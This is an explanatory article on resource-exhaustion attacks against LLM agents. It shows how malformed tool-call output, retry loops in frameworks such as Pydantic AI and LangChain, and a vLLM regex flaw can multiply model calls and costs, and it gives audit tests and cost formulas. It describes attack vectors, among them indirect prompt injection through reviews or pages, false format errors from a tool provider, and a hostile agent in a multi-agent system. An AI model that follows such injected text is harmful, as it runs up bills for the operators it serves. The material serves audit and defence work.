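# Resource-exhaustion attacks on LLM agents through malformed output formats

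## How an agent reads its model's output, and what happens when it cannot

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot look up an order or send an email by itself. An agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly, reads the text it produces, and carries out the actions written there. A resource-exhaustion attack makes an agent spend far more computing time or money on a task than the task needs.

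An attacker can exhaust an agent's resources through the format of the model's output. When the program cannot read what the model wrote, it usually asks the model again, and each new attempt takes more time and money. Someone who can make the reading fail repeatedly, or make a good output look like a bad one, can run up the cost while sending very little. Few researchers have studied this attack by itself. Most work on exhausting LLMs concerns inputs that make a model write far too much, and much of what anyone can say about format failures is inferred from those attacks.

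### The agent loop

Models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Commercial providers usually charge by the token for both input and output.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions must all fit inside it. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) lists windows for 2024 models from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o to more than two million for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and notes that a single web page in raw HTML can take up hundreds of thousands. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent normally resends the accumulated history each time, and the input grows with every step. Developers can also cap the length of a single reply, usually at far fewer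 tokens than the window holds.

The developer first gives the model a list of tools (functions the agent can run, such as a database search) and a schema for each, which defines the fields, types and allowed values that a call must follow. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. A parser turns the text into data, and a validator checks the data against the schema. If both steps succeed, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop stops when the model writes a final answer or a stop phrase the developer chose in advance. Sypherd suggests a phrase that is easy to parse and unlikely to appear by accident, such as TERMINATE.

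Models often write tool calls in JSON, a notation that puts named fields inside curly braces. Software can read JSON easily, but one missing character can leave it unable to read any of the text.

### One missing brace

Take an invented online shop whose agent answers questions about deliveries. It has a single tool, `get_order`, which accepts an order number as a string of five digits. A customer asks where order 48213 is. The model should write this:

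```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}}
```

It writes this:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}
```

The call closes its inner brace but not its outer one. A person would immediately see which order to look up, but Python's standard JSON parser reaches the end of the line and returns the error `Expecting ',' delimiter: line 1 column 57 (char 56)`, so the tool never runs. The error gives the right position but the wrong fix, since adding a comma there would produce another malformed call.

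The agent now adds the failed call to the history, followed by a short message that the call was not valid JSON, with the parser's error and an instruction to send the complete call again. On the second attempt the model writes both braces. The tool runs and returns the parcel's status, and one more model call turns that status into a sentence for the customer, who notices at most a short pause. The job takes three model calls instead of two, and the extra call's input includes the whole original input plus the failed call and the error message.

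Sypherd calls this an informed retry, because the model sees its bad output and the reason for the rejection. In a static retry, the agent sends the same prompt again and changes only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes while writing. In an external retry, the agent copies the relevant history into a separate call and gives the model a different role, such as debugger. Static retries suit short prompts whose output software can check with little computation, which largely describes the shop's tool call. Informed and external retries depend on the quality of the error message. According to Sypherd, models are poor at locating errors but good at correcting them once shown where they are. Developers therefore have good reason to build agents that act on error messages, but an attacker who can supply a false message can exploit this.

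### Four kinds of malformed output

Output is malformed when the receiving software cannot parse it, or when it parses but does not match the schema. Malformed output comes in four kinds in practice, and the order-lookup agent could encounter all of them.

| Kind | What the model might write | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | The call without its last brace | The parser returns an error |
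| Valid syntax, broken schema | A field named `order_number` where the schema has `order_id` | The parser accepts the text and the validator rejects it |
| Prose where a call was due | A sentence promising to check order 48213 | The parser finds no call; the agent reports an error or takes the sentence for a final answer |
| Output cut off at the token limit | A call that ends in the middle of the order number | The parser returns an error much like the one for broken syntax |

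The last kind is easy to misdiagnose because a parser can't distinguish a call cut off by the cap on reply length from one that lost its brace by chance. Providers commonly send a separate code with the reply to show why the model stopped writing. An agent that ignores this code will ask again under the same cap and get another incomplete call. The shop's call is too short to reach any sensible cap, but a model that reasons at length before writing the call, or has to copy a long document into an argument, can easily reach one.

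Many agents treat any reply without a tool call as the end of the task. If the model writes that it will check something instead of calling a tool, the customer receives that promise and nothing further happens. This fails the customer but uses few resources. Resource use climbs only if the developer has set the agent to keep prompting the model until it makes a call.

The failures described above do not include answers that are well formed but wrong. If the model swaps two digits in an order number and writes 48231, the call still parses, matches the schema and runs. The tool then returns details of someone else's parcel or finds no parcel. This may lead to more model calls if the customer objects or the model tries another number, but no parser or validator triggers those calls, and stricter format checks would not prevent them.

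### When asking again helps

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so many format errors do not recur on a second attempt. Suppose the shop's model misformats one call in twenty and each attempt is independent. Two attempts in a row then fail once in 400 requests, and three in a row once in 8,000. Allowing two retries would therefore prevent nearly all failed requests while adding few extra calls.

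Retries matter even more in long tasks. Sypherd warns that chaining model calls compounds the risk of failure until, in a long sequence, some failure is close to inevitable. If 2 percent of calls fail, a task of fifty calls has about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one bad output. An agent that stopped at the first bad output would fail most such tasks, so disabling retries is rarely practical.

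These calculations assume that attempts fail independently, but many causes persist from one attempt to the next. The cap on reply length may be too low for the task. The schema may require a value that the model has no way to determine. A document in the context window may keep steering the model towards another format, and it is still there when the agent retries, along with the failed attempt. A static retry changes the random choices but doesn't remove the cause. An informed retry is more likely to succeed, provided the error message is accurate and the model can fix the fault.

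An attacker therefore tries to replace a random cause of failure with a lasting one, which need not make every attempt fail. If a crafted input raised the failure rate from 5 percent to 90 percent, an agent with no retry limit would need ten attempts on average instead of barely more than one. Much real software does set a retry limit, though the limits vary widely. The agent can learn almost nothing about the cause from the first failure, because a chance slip and a deliberate trap can produce the same error text. It can tell them apart only when the error keeps coming back.

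### Who could cause the failure

The user is the most obvious potential attacker. A customer of the shop can type anything into the chat box, including a request that is hard to express in JSON or a demand for some other format, and the shop pays for the resulting model calls.

Someone who writes a web page or document can do similar harm without contacting the shop. If the agent reads product reviews or a supplier's page while it works, any instructions in that text enter its context window. This is indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, and it is indirect when the input comes from content the agent reads rather than directly from a user.

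HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool responses all reach the model in one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream marks which tokens the model should treat as instructions. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks.) Database software solved the equivalent problem by separating commands from data, but HackerDNA sees no counterpart for language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that an injection stored in an agent's long-term memory taints every later session that reads from it.

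A tool provider has a simpler method. Suppose the shop's agent calls a courier's tracking service. The courier, or someone who has broken into its servers, can answer a valid call with a false format error, a message saying that the model's valid output was malformed or incomplete. The agent then asks the model for a correction, even though the output had passed the shop's own parser.

Another agent can take any of these roles. In a multi-agent system, each agent's output becomes another's input, so an agent under an attacker's control can send other agents text they cannot parse, or it can reject what they send back. A faulty agent would cause the same failures, and so would a supplier who renamed a field without notice, so an unusually high bill does not by itself prove an attack.

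### Unbounded consumption

Security engineers distinguish denial of service from denial of wallet. Denial of service makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users, as when the shop's agent is so busy correcting tool calls that other customers wait or get nothing. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's bill, whether or not the service stops.

Either one is attractive because the attacker spends less than the victim. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as letting an adversary cause excessive resource use without having to "invest equivalent work". Kaplan-Moss, a software engineer writing in 2020, called this difference leverage and ranked denial-of-service risks by it. He reasoned that if an attacker must spend thousands of dollars to bring down one server, the defender can probably add servers faster than the attacker can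 add money. This is less reassuring for an agent that runs on a pay-per-use model, because the victim pays for all the extra capacity that keeps the service up.

OWASP calls the wider category unbounded consumption. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model), and includes both denial of service and denial of wallet. None of the entry's seven examples, which range from floods of input to copying a model by querying it, involves a rejected output, so malformed-output attacks belong in the category because of their effect. The 2026 wording, as quoted by Invicti, is closer to the mechanism. It describes attackers triggering expensive computation through "crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows", and a retry loop that an outsider keeps running is a manipulated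 workflow by any ordinary reading.

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list of LLM application risks to sixth in the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reproduces OWASP's chart of the changes, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the same position. The rank should not carry much weight in judging this particular attack. Three-quarters of it comes from a vote among practitioners, according to Invicti, and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The category also includes stolen credentials and model copying, so its rank is little evidence of how often malformed output causes the damage.

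Two related entries on the list help define the boundary of this risk. The swapped digits in order 48231 are closer to misinformation, seventh on the list, which covers credible but wrong output that drives a decision or an action. Improper output handling, tenth on the list, covers model output that reaches other software without validation. Strict validation is the standard remedy, but each rejection can trigger another model call. A team that loosened its validator to reduce retries would lower the risk of resource exhaustion but raise the risk of improper output handling.

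The 2025 entry recommends, among other remedies for unbounded consumption, limiting how many requests a single source can make in a given time. This is less effective against retries than it seems because, as HackerDNA observes, requests vary in cost. The customer's question about order 48213 counts as one request whether the agent calls its model twice or forty times.

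## Finding every place where a malformed output triggers another model call

The number of model calls behind one customer question depends on how many parts of the software can call the model again, and the agent's developer usually wrote few of those parts. Most teams build on an agent framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, and the framework sends requests through the model provider's client library. *Retries*, a documentation page for the Python framework Pydantic AI, lists eight layers at which a run can retry and warns that they do not share limits.

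An audit needs four facts about each layer: what it treats as a failure, what it adds to the context window and so to every later call, how many retries it allows by default, and what happens when the retries run out. Most of these facts are in the documentation, and a short test can supply the rest.

### The serving engine

A serving engine runs the model on a server and returns its output over the network. Teams that buy access from a commercial provider never see this software, but teams that host an open-weight model install it themselves, and vLLM is a common choice.

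An engine with tool support contains the first parser, which searches the model's raw text for a tool call and passes on what it finds as structured data. The parser fails when it does not recognise a call the model attempted. The engine normally adds nothing to the context and does not query the model again, so it has no retry limit to check. However, its response determines which later layer retries. If the agent receives the failed call as ordinary text, the framework may reject it or treat it as the final answer. If it receives a server error, the network client may resend the whole request.

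### The framework's parser and validator

Pydantic AI calls the model again to correct a final answer that fails validation or a developer's own check. It also retries when the response contains nothing usable, such as reasoning with no answer. By default, it retries once, and a second failure ends the run with an exception.

The correction request includes the validation errors, which can contain the rejected output and any untrusted user text repeated in it. Pydantic AI therefore puts the errors between tags, under a line that attributes them to the application's validation, but it leaves the text between the tags unchanged. A customer message that caused the failure can reappear in the retry. The failed attempts also stay in the history, so a later run that reuses the history includes them in its context from the start.

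LangChain, another Python framework, has a looser default. According to LangChain's *Structured output*, its `create_agent` function can get a structured answer through a provider strategy or a tool strategy. Under the provider strategy, the model's provider enforces the schema. Under the tool strategy, LangChain presents the schema to the model as an artificial tool and validates the model's output. In the source code in Supermodel Tools' *_handle_structured_output_error()*, only the tool strategy retries, by returning the error to the model in a tool message. LangChain's documentation gives no separate limit on these retries. If the developer supplies only a schema, LangChain picks the strategy using the information it has about the model. Switching to a cheaper model without native support for structured output can therefore add a retry loop with no other change to the code.

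The loop ends at the step limit of LangGraph, the lower-level library on which LangChain agents run. A LangChain reference page gives the default as 25 steps, and a step can be a model call or a tool run. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* page describes the exception that occurs when an agent hits the limit. That page and a LangChain troubleshooting guide both show how to increase the limit, using 1,000 as the example value, so an auditor should check the configuration for an increased limit.

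Ordinary faults can make an agent use up all its allowed iterations. In *Create_agent + ToolStrategy*, a LangChain forum post that mentions no attacker, a developer on version 1.0.2 describes an agent that combined real tools with structured output and kept retrying until it hit a limit of 30 iterations.

Upgrades can also change whether a malformed output triggers another model call. LangChain's *Handle parsing errors* describes an older JavaScript agent that stops with an error unless the developer turns on retries.

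A search through the agent's own retry settings will miss one more retry path, because it sits outside the agent. LangChain's chains, which are fixed sequences of prompt, model and parser, have no built-in retry, but a developer can wrap the parser in an `OutputFixingParser`. When parsing fails, this wrapper sends the malformed output, the format instructions and the error to a model in a separate call. Sypherd would class this as an external retry.

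### The tool's argument checks

A tool call can parse and still fail. Pydantic AI sends the model a correction request when the arguments don't match the tool's schema, the tool explicitly requests a retry, the tool times out, or the tool does not exist. The model receives the error as the result of its call. By default, Pydantic AI again allows one retry, and if that also fails, the run ends with an exception.

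This limit is less strict than it looks. The framework counts failures separately for each tool name and resets the count when the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run. Invented tool names also get their own counts, so a model that invents a new name each time never reaches the limit. A developer can also have a tool report a plain failure, which prompts the model to adapt without using up a retry. In all these cases, only the general limits on a run apply, including a default of 50 model requests. A remote service that returns its error message as ordinary text probably also escapes the count, since the framework would record the call as a success.

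LangChain distinguishes between a call the tool cannot accept and a tool that fails while running. According to its *Release notes*, version 1.0.0a1 keeps the old default for the first case, sending the model a message to correct its mistake. In the second case, the agent now raises an exception instead of asking the model to retry, in order to avoid loops. Developers can override the default, so the auditor has to check the setting as well as the version.

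### The coordinating agent

In a multi-agent system, a coordinating agent hands out tasks and may reassign one that fails. The failure is often an exception that a sub-agent raised after running out of its own retries or steps. In another forum post, *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer asks how a parent agent can catch a sub-agent's step-limit error and retry with different parameters, or fall back to a safe path.

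Retrying at this level is reasonable, but it resets the sub-agent's limits. Pydantic notes that Pydantic AI does not restart runs automatically. The developer's code does that, and each new run starts with fresh retry and usage limits and only the history that the code passes to it. No documented default covers this layer, so the auditor has to look for exception handlers around each agent run. If the coordinator is a model that receives the error and selects the next action, the only firm limit may be the one on the coordinator's own steps.

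### The network client

The network client resends a request after a rate limit, a server error or a dropped connection, but not after a malformed tool call in an otherwise successful response. Resending adds nothing to the context and is invisible to the agent, but the provider bills tokens for any attempt that reaches the model. Most providers' client libraries make three attempts by default, according to Pydantic. Those for Google, Mistral and Hugging Face make one, and AWS Bedrock's makes five. If every attempt fails, the agent receives the error.

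Some frameworks add their own retries on top of the client's. According to Strands Agents' *Retry strategies*, the framework makes up to six attempts at a model call, with waits that double from 4 to 64 seconds, so a call that keeps failing spends just over two minutes waiting before it raises an exception. Temporal, a workflow engine that records the steps of a long-running program and repeats those that fail, retries a model request without limit unless the developer sets a maximum. It does not retry after errors that another attempt cannot fix. When retry layers are nested, their limits multiply, and Pydantic's worked example reaches 18 network requests for one final answer.

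Pydantic AI also lets developers install a hook that inspects a response, rejects it and repeats the request. The hook can make up to 100 attempts at one step. Rejected attempts do not count towards the limit of 50 requests, but their tokens count towards any token limit the developer has set. Only the accepted response enters the history, and its metadata lists the failed attempts. Using such a hook to filter out malformed output would create a loop that the ordinary retry limits do not govern.

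### Defaults in five frameworks

Retry settings with similar names can have very different defaults. Instructor, a library that validates model output and feeds the errors back, defaults to zero retries, according to its *Retry mechanisms*. Narrative, a hosted platform, fixes the number at ten, separately from its limit on rounds of tool use, according to its *Structured output retries exhausted*. A run that exhausts those retries therefore makes 11 model calls for the final answer.

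| Software | Version and date | What sets off a retry | Default limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | Version 2, December 2026 | Bad tool arguments, unknown tool, tool timeout, invalid or empty final answer | 1 retry per tool name and 1 for the final answer; 50 requests per run | Exception |
| LangChain agents on LangGraph | LangGraph 1.2.24, 20 November 2026 | Invalid structured answer under the tool strategy | No separate limit given; 25 steps per run | Exception |
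| Instructor | Online documentation, December 2026 | Output that fails validation or parsing | 0 retries | Optional exception |
| Narrative | Hosted service, December 2026 | Final answer that breaks the schema | 10 retries | Run fails with an error |
| Strands Agents | Online documentation, December 2026 | Failed model call | 6 attempts, including the first | Exception |

Some projects count retries and others count attempts. The limit of six in Strands Agents includes the original call. According to *Retry policies*, LogicGrid, a small .NET framework, allows three retries for malformed JSON, or four attempts in total. Documentation can also describe a newer release than the one a team has installed, so the figures in the table are starting points for testing.

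### Three published retry policies

Published retry rules from research systems show that what the code does after reaching the retry limit matters a great deal. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Each agent had to reply in JSON with a choice and its reasoning. The code first tried to repair a bad reply locally, for instance by adding missing braces, which requires no model call. If that failed, it called the model again, up to ten times in all, and then substituted "GREEN", the choice to cooperate.

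Server failures and format failures counted toward the same limit of ten attempts. One simulated network had 625 agents, so a fault that affected all of them would have raised the number of calls per round from 625 to 6,250. The choice substituted after ten failures would also have counted as cooperation, which the study was trying to measure. Bad formatting caused neither problem in the main experiments, because the researchers saw no parsing failures with the model they used there. A default action like this would be more dangerous in a commercial agent, since anyone able to force ten failures could predict the agent's next action.

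*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a much lower limit in a similar setting, a game in which four agents exchange one-word messages and then choose an action. If a model's reply was malformed, the program re-prompted it once with a reminder of the schema. If the second reply also failed, the program flagged the round and left it out of the results, so each decision took at most two attempts. The reminder mattered because the researchers set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum, and an unchanged prompt would mostly have produced the same bad reply. An attacker could waste little money under this policy but could easily stop the work, since two bad replies are enough to discard a round.

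The third policy belongs to GTA1, an agent that operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) measured where such agents spend their time. GTA1's planning model can retry three times if it produces no valid plan within the set of allowed actions. Planning is also the agent's slowest part, taking about 75 percent of the time on a sample of 39 tasks, partly because GTA1 requests several candidate plans in parallel at every step. If the retry limit applies separately to each step, as the description suggests, a task of 100 steps allows 300 retries. A limit of three per step can therefore allow more retries over a whole task than a limit of ten on a single answer.

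### When the parser itself exhausts the server

A parser can use up a server's capacity even if no retry follows. In May 2025 the maintainers of vLLM disclosed such a fault in the code that recognises Python-style tool calls. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48887 Detail* (2025) traces it to a complex regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The fault affects versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0.

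Many regular-expression engines backtrack. When a match fails, the engine returns to the most recent point with an untried option and tries it. This is usually fast, but a repetition inside another repetition can create an enormous number of options. The textbook pattern `(a+)+b` matches one or more groups of one or more a's, followed by a b. A text of only a's can never match, but the engine still tries every way of dividing the letters into groups before it reports a failure.

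A row of *n* letters has 2^(*n*−1) such divisions, so three letters have four and thirty have about 537 million. Programmers call this catastrophic backtracking. NVD describes the same structure in vLLM's pattern, which has nested repetitions and optional groups, and warns that an attacker could severely slow the service or make it unavailable.

The worst inputs for such a pattern tend to be malformed outputs that resemble a tool call for a long stretch and then break the format. Because this parser reads the model's output, an attacker would presumably have to get the model to produce such text, for example by having it copy a string from the prompt. The stalled parser then uses up the server's processor time, not tokens. Retries could still make the attack worse. If the client times out while the parser is stuck and resends the request, the model writes another reply that stalls the parser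 again.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) rates the fault 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needs network access and low privileges but no action by another user, and the attack affects only availability. Version 0.9.0 fixes the fault. A team that hosts its own model should check its engine's version and advisories at each upgrade, including entries under CWE-1333, the catalogue number for inefficient regular expressions. Other text-processing parts of an agent need the same check. OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026) records a denial-of-service fault in the text-template feature of AutoGPT, an agent platform, in versions before 0.6.52. That feature does not parse tool calls, but it too can exhaust a server's resources.

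### Counting calls with a fixed bad output

An auditor can measure most of these limits without any attack text by using fault injection, which means causing a chosen failure on purpose and watching how the system responds. The auditor replaces the model with a small function that always returns the same malformed output, runs one task, and counts how often the agent calls the function. The test uses no tokens because no real model runs.

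Pydantic AI includes a stand-in model for this purpose. In the following test for the invented shop, the function always writes `order_number` where the schema requires `order_id`:

```python
from pydantic_ai import Agent, ModelResponse, ToolCallPart, UnexpectedModelBehavior
from pydantic_ai.models.function import FunctionModel

calls = 0

def wrong_field(messages, info):
    global calls
    calls += 1
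    return ModelResponse(parts=[ToolCallPart('get_order', {'order_number': '48213'})])

agent = Agent(FunctionModel(wrong_field))

@agent.tool_plain
def get_order(order_id: str) -> str:
    return 'Out for delivery'

try:
    agent.run_sync('Where is order 48213?')
except UnexpectedModelBehavior:
    print(calls)
```

Under the documented defaults, the test should print 2, for the original call and one retry. The auditor should then vary the fault, because a test that repeats one error would miss two gaps. If the function returns a different made-up tool name on every call, the documented rules imply that the run will continue to the limit of 50 requests and end with a different exception. A function that alternates between valid and invalid tool calls should also reach that limit.

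LangChain's developers use the same technique in their test suite. Supermodel Tools' *test_structured_output_parsing_error_with_retry()* gives the agent a fake model with scripted tool calls, lets it retry after a parsing error, and checks that the conversation ends with a correct answer after exactly five messages. This confirms that a retry can succeed. To find the retry limit, the auditor would script only malformed calls and record where the run stops.

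Each of the other layers needs the fault in a different place:

- For the network client, a dummy server returns a server error to every request and counts the requests that arrive.
- For a tool, a stub rejects all arguments, first with an exception and then with the same complaint as ordinary text, because frameworks may count only the first.
- For a coordinating agent, a stub sub-agent always fails, and the count is the number of times the coordinator starts it.
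- For the serving engine's parser, the auditor runs the parser alone on near-miss strings of increasing length and measures time instead of calls. If the time roughly doubles with each added character, the parser has the vLLM problem.

A final run should use the whole system, with the counter at the network boundary. The conversation history is a poor substitute because it omits the network client's attempts, and in Pydantic AI the last rejection before the limit appears only as an exception.

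### Searching automatically with AgentDoS

Hand-written stubs test only the places the auditor already knows about. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a tool that searches an agent's source code for places where a user can exhaust resources and then tries to exhaust them. The tool looks for exhaustion of memory and disk space and does not count tokens or retries. Its results are therefore evidence about how well agents limit resources in general, but others could adapt its search method.

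AgentDoS first analyses the source code without running it. It finds every operation that stores data in memory or on disk and works out whether the agent releases the data after one exchange, at the end of the chat session or never. An attacker can build up data over many requests unless the agent releases it after each exchange, in which case a single request has to fill the memory or disk. The tool then discards operations that user input cannot reach or that already have a size limit.

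In the second stage, a language model writes an ordinary-looking request meant to reach one of the remaining operations. AgentDoS sends the request to the running agent, measures how close it came to the operation and how much memory or disk the agent used, and has the language model revise the best candidates. It repeats this until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes have passed. Security researchers call this fuzzing. Older fuzzers change their inputs at random, often bit by bit, which rarely produces a sentence that makes an agent download a large file.

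Luo and colleagues ran the tool on 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Manual review confirmed all 36. Fifteen, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, have identifiers in the public CVE catalogue. The search took about six processor-hours and $44 in model fees per agent. Revising the requests contributed most, since the tool found only 16 of the 36 vulnerabilities without that step.

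The reported detection rate of 94.7 percent is probably too high. It comes from a list of 38 vulnerabilities, 36 of which AgentDoS had found. The researchers found the other two by checking a random sample of 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations that the tool had not flagged. If the other unflagged operations are vulnerable at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 40 vulnerabilities and found about half of the total. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that an agent can be vulnerable even when such a tool flags nothing.

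Luo and colleagues deliberately left out the cost of model calls, arguing that agents mostly use models from large providers, whose isolation between customers keeps one user's heavy use from affecting others. That argument is fair for denial of service, but it does not cover denial of wallet. An adapted version of their prototype could target each line of code that calls the model after an error and measure the number of calls instead of memory. A team would need permission to build on the original, because the public record for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) restricts the prototype to researchers who pass a review.

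## Calculating the extra tokens, money and time

Because the agent resends its history, each attempt costs more than the last, and a few long failures can cost more than many short ones. The number of model calls is therefore not enough to determine the total cost. The calculation starts with the expected number of attempts and converts it into tokens, dollars and seconds.

### The amplification factor

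Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow models down, define the amplification factor as follows:

amplification factor = *M*(attack input) / median of *M* over matched benign inputs

*M* is whatever the tester measures, such as tokens, seconds or energy. The tester must run the benign inputs with the same model, settings, hardware and type of task as the attack. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the denominator is *M* measured on the unaltered original. For the online shop, a tester would ask about order 48213 twice, once with the attacker's text in a product review and once without it.

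The tester must choose the benign inputs without looking at any quantity that the attack changes. Comparing a runaway output only with other long outputs, for example, would hide the effect. Most ordinary runs need no retries, so dividing retries under attack by retries in normal use usually means dividing by zero. Model calls and tokens avoid this problem because every run uses some. The tester should also report the absolute increase next to the ratio, because a large ratio may only reflect a tiny baseline.

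Some papers divide the output length by the length of the attacker's prompt, which gives much larger numbers. ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes reasoning models write very long outputs, has a reported ratio of 286.7. According to Gu and colleagues, its outputs average 18,759 tokens but are only six to seven times as long as those for benign queries. These figures imply prompts of about 65 tokens and normal outputs of roughly 3,000, so an ordinary question of the same length would have a ratio above 40.

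The output-to-prompt ratio is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because a customer who types into the shop's chat box pays nothing per token. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing the attacker's cost with the victim's only in a common unit, such as money, and counting failed attempts toward the attacker's cost.

### Expected attempts under a retry limit

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and the agent allows *n* retries. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability *p*, and the third only if both fail, which has probability *p*². Adding these probabilities up to the last retry gives the expected number of attempts:

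1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = (1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − *p*)

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) applies this formula to web services that resend failed requests to one another. The formula works equally well for an agent's format retries. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 3, it gives 1.417 attempts. As *p* approaches 1, the result approaches *n* + 1, or 4 here.

The crafted input that raises the shop's failure rate from 5 to 90 percent also raises the expected number of attempts from 1.05 to 3.44 when three retries are allowed. This is an amplification factor of 3.3 in model calls. If every attempt failed, the factor would be 3.8, the maximum under this retry limit. The configured maximum output length similarly limits attacks that lengthen outputs. Gu and colleagues observe that when an attack reaches that maximum, the reported factor depends mostly on the ratio of the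 maximum to the normal output length. A factor measured on one deployment is therefore a poor estimate for another with different limits.

### Retries inside retries

When *d* layers each allow *n* retries, Mehan and Saluja bound the load on the innermost service by raising the single-layer result to the power *d*:

((1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − *p*))ᵈ

Three layers with *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 3 give a bound of 2.85.

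For layers wrapped around a single model call, the true figure is usually much lower, because an outer layer retries only after the inner layer has used all its attempts. At *p* = 0.3, four attempts in a row all fail less than 1% of the time. If errors are independent, three nested layers of four attempts are equivalent to one layer of 64 attempts. The expected number of calls is then (1 − *p*⁶⁴) / (1 − *p*), or 1.43, so the two outer layers add about one call per hundred requests.

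| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected calls, one layer | Expected calls, three nested layers with independent errors | Bound for three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.85 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 9.99 | 40.7 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 64 |

When failure is certain, every layer uses all its attempts and the system reaches the bound of 64 calls. The actual number of calls is also closer to the bound when each layer can reject a result for its own reasons, as when a coordinating agent rejects an answer that the validator accepted.

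The same average failure rate can lead to many more calls when failures cluster on particular requests. Suppose 30 percent of requests contain something that makes every attempt fail, while the rest always succeed. The average is still 0.3, but three nested layers make 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.9 calls per request instead of 1.43. An auditor should therefore check for clustering before using an average in any of these formulas.

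Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services. In the worst scenario, 60 percent of requests failed at each of three services, and the bound was 10.30. The measured load rose only by a factor of 1.34, mainly because the simulated services dropped requests once their queues were full. Spreading the retries over time also lowered the peak. This offers little reassurance to someone whose agent buys model calls from a large provider, which may process and bill every retry until the account reaches its rate limit.

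### Tokens in a growing context

Let *C* be the number of tokens the model reads on the first attempt, *o* the length of each failed output and *e* the length of each error message. If the agent keeps everything, the second attempt reads *C* + *o* + *e* tokens and the third reads *C* + 2(*o* + *e*). Over *k* attempts, the totals are:

tokens read = *kC* + (*o* + *e*)*k*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens written = *ko*

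The squared term arises because each retry resends the earlier failed outputs. If a layer repeats the original request unchanged, as a network client does, the term disappears and the agent reads only *kC* tokens.

Suppose the shop's instructions, tool descriptions and conversation take up 6,000 tokens, each failed output has 400 and each error message has 200. In the last row of the table, the starting context and error messages are the same size, but each output is 16,384 tokens long. This could happen if the model kept reaching an output cap of that size and the agent sent the incomplete text back to the model every time.

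| Attempts | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 400 | $0.016 | $0.019 |
| 4 | 27,600 | 1,600 | $0.071 | $0.037 |
| 16 | 168,000 | 6,400 | $0.400 | $0.117 |
| 4, with long outputs | 123,504 | 65,536 | $0.902 | $0.802 |

Sixteen attempts use 28 times as many input tokens as one. In short loops, most of that input is the original context, which is resent with every attempt. The resent failures add up to the same amount only after 21 attempts, when each of the two totals 126,000 tokens.

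With nested retry layers, the total also depends on whether an outer retry resets the history. If all 64 calls share one growing history, the model reads about 1.59 million tokens. If the history resets after every four calls, it reads 441,600. The model writes 25,600 tokens either way. Without caching, the total cost is $3.44 with the shared history and $1.14 with resets.

### Pricing the loop

The costs above use the standard rates for GPT-6.2 Sol in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026. A million ordinary input tokens cost $2, and a million output tokens cost $10. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including those for caching. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as Sol in every category.

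Prompt caching lets a provider save its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. On GPT-6.2 Sol, saving a million tokens to the cache costs $2.50 and reading them back costs $0.10. The cached column is calculated for a cache that starts empty, where each call saves its new tokens and the next call reads all of them back. A single call costs slightly more than it would without caching, because no later call reuses the tokens it saved.

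Caching removes 71 percent of the cost of sixteen short attempts but only 11 percent of the cost of four long ones, because it does not discount output. The cap of 16,384 tokens is also low by current standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for that model, and an output of that length costs $6.40 at the model's rate of $50 per million tokens.

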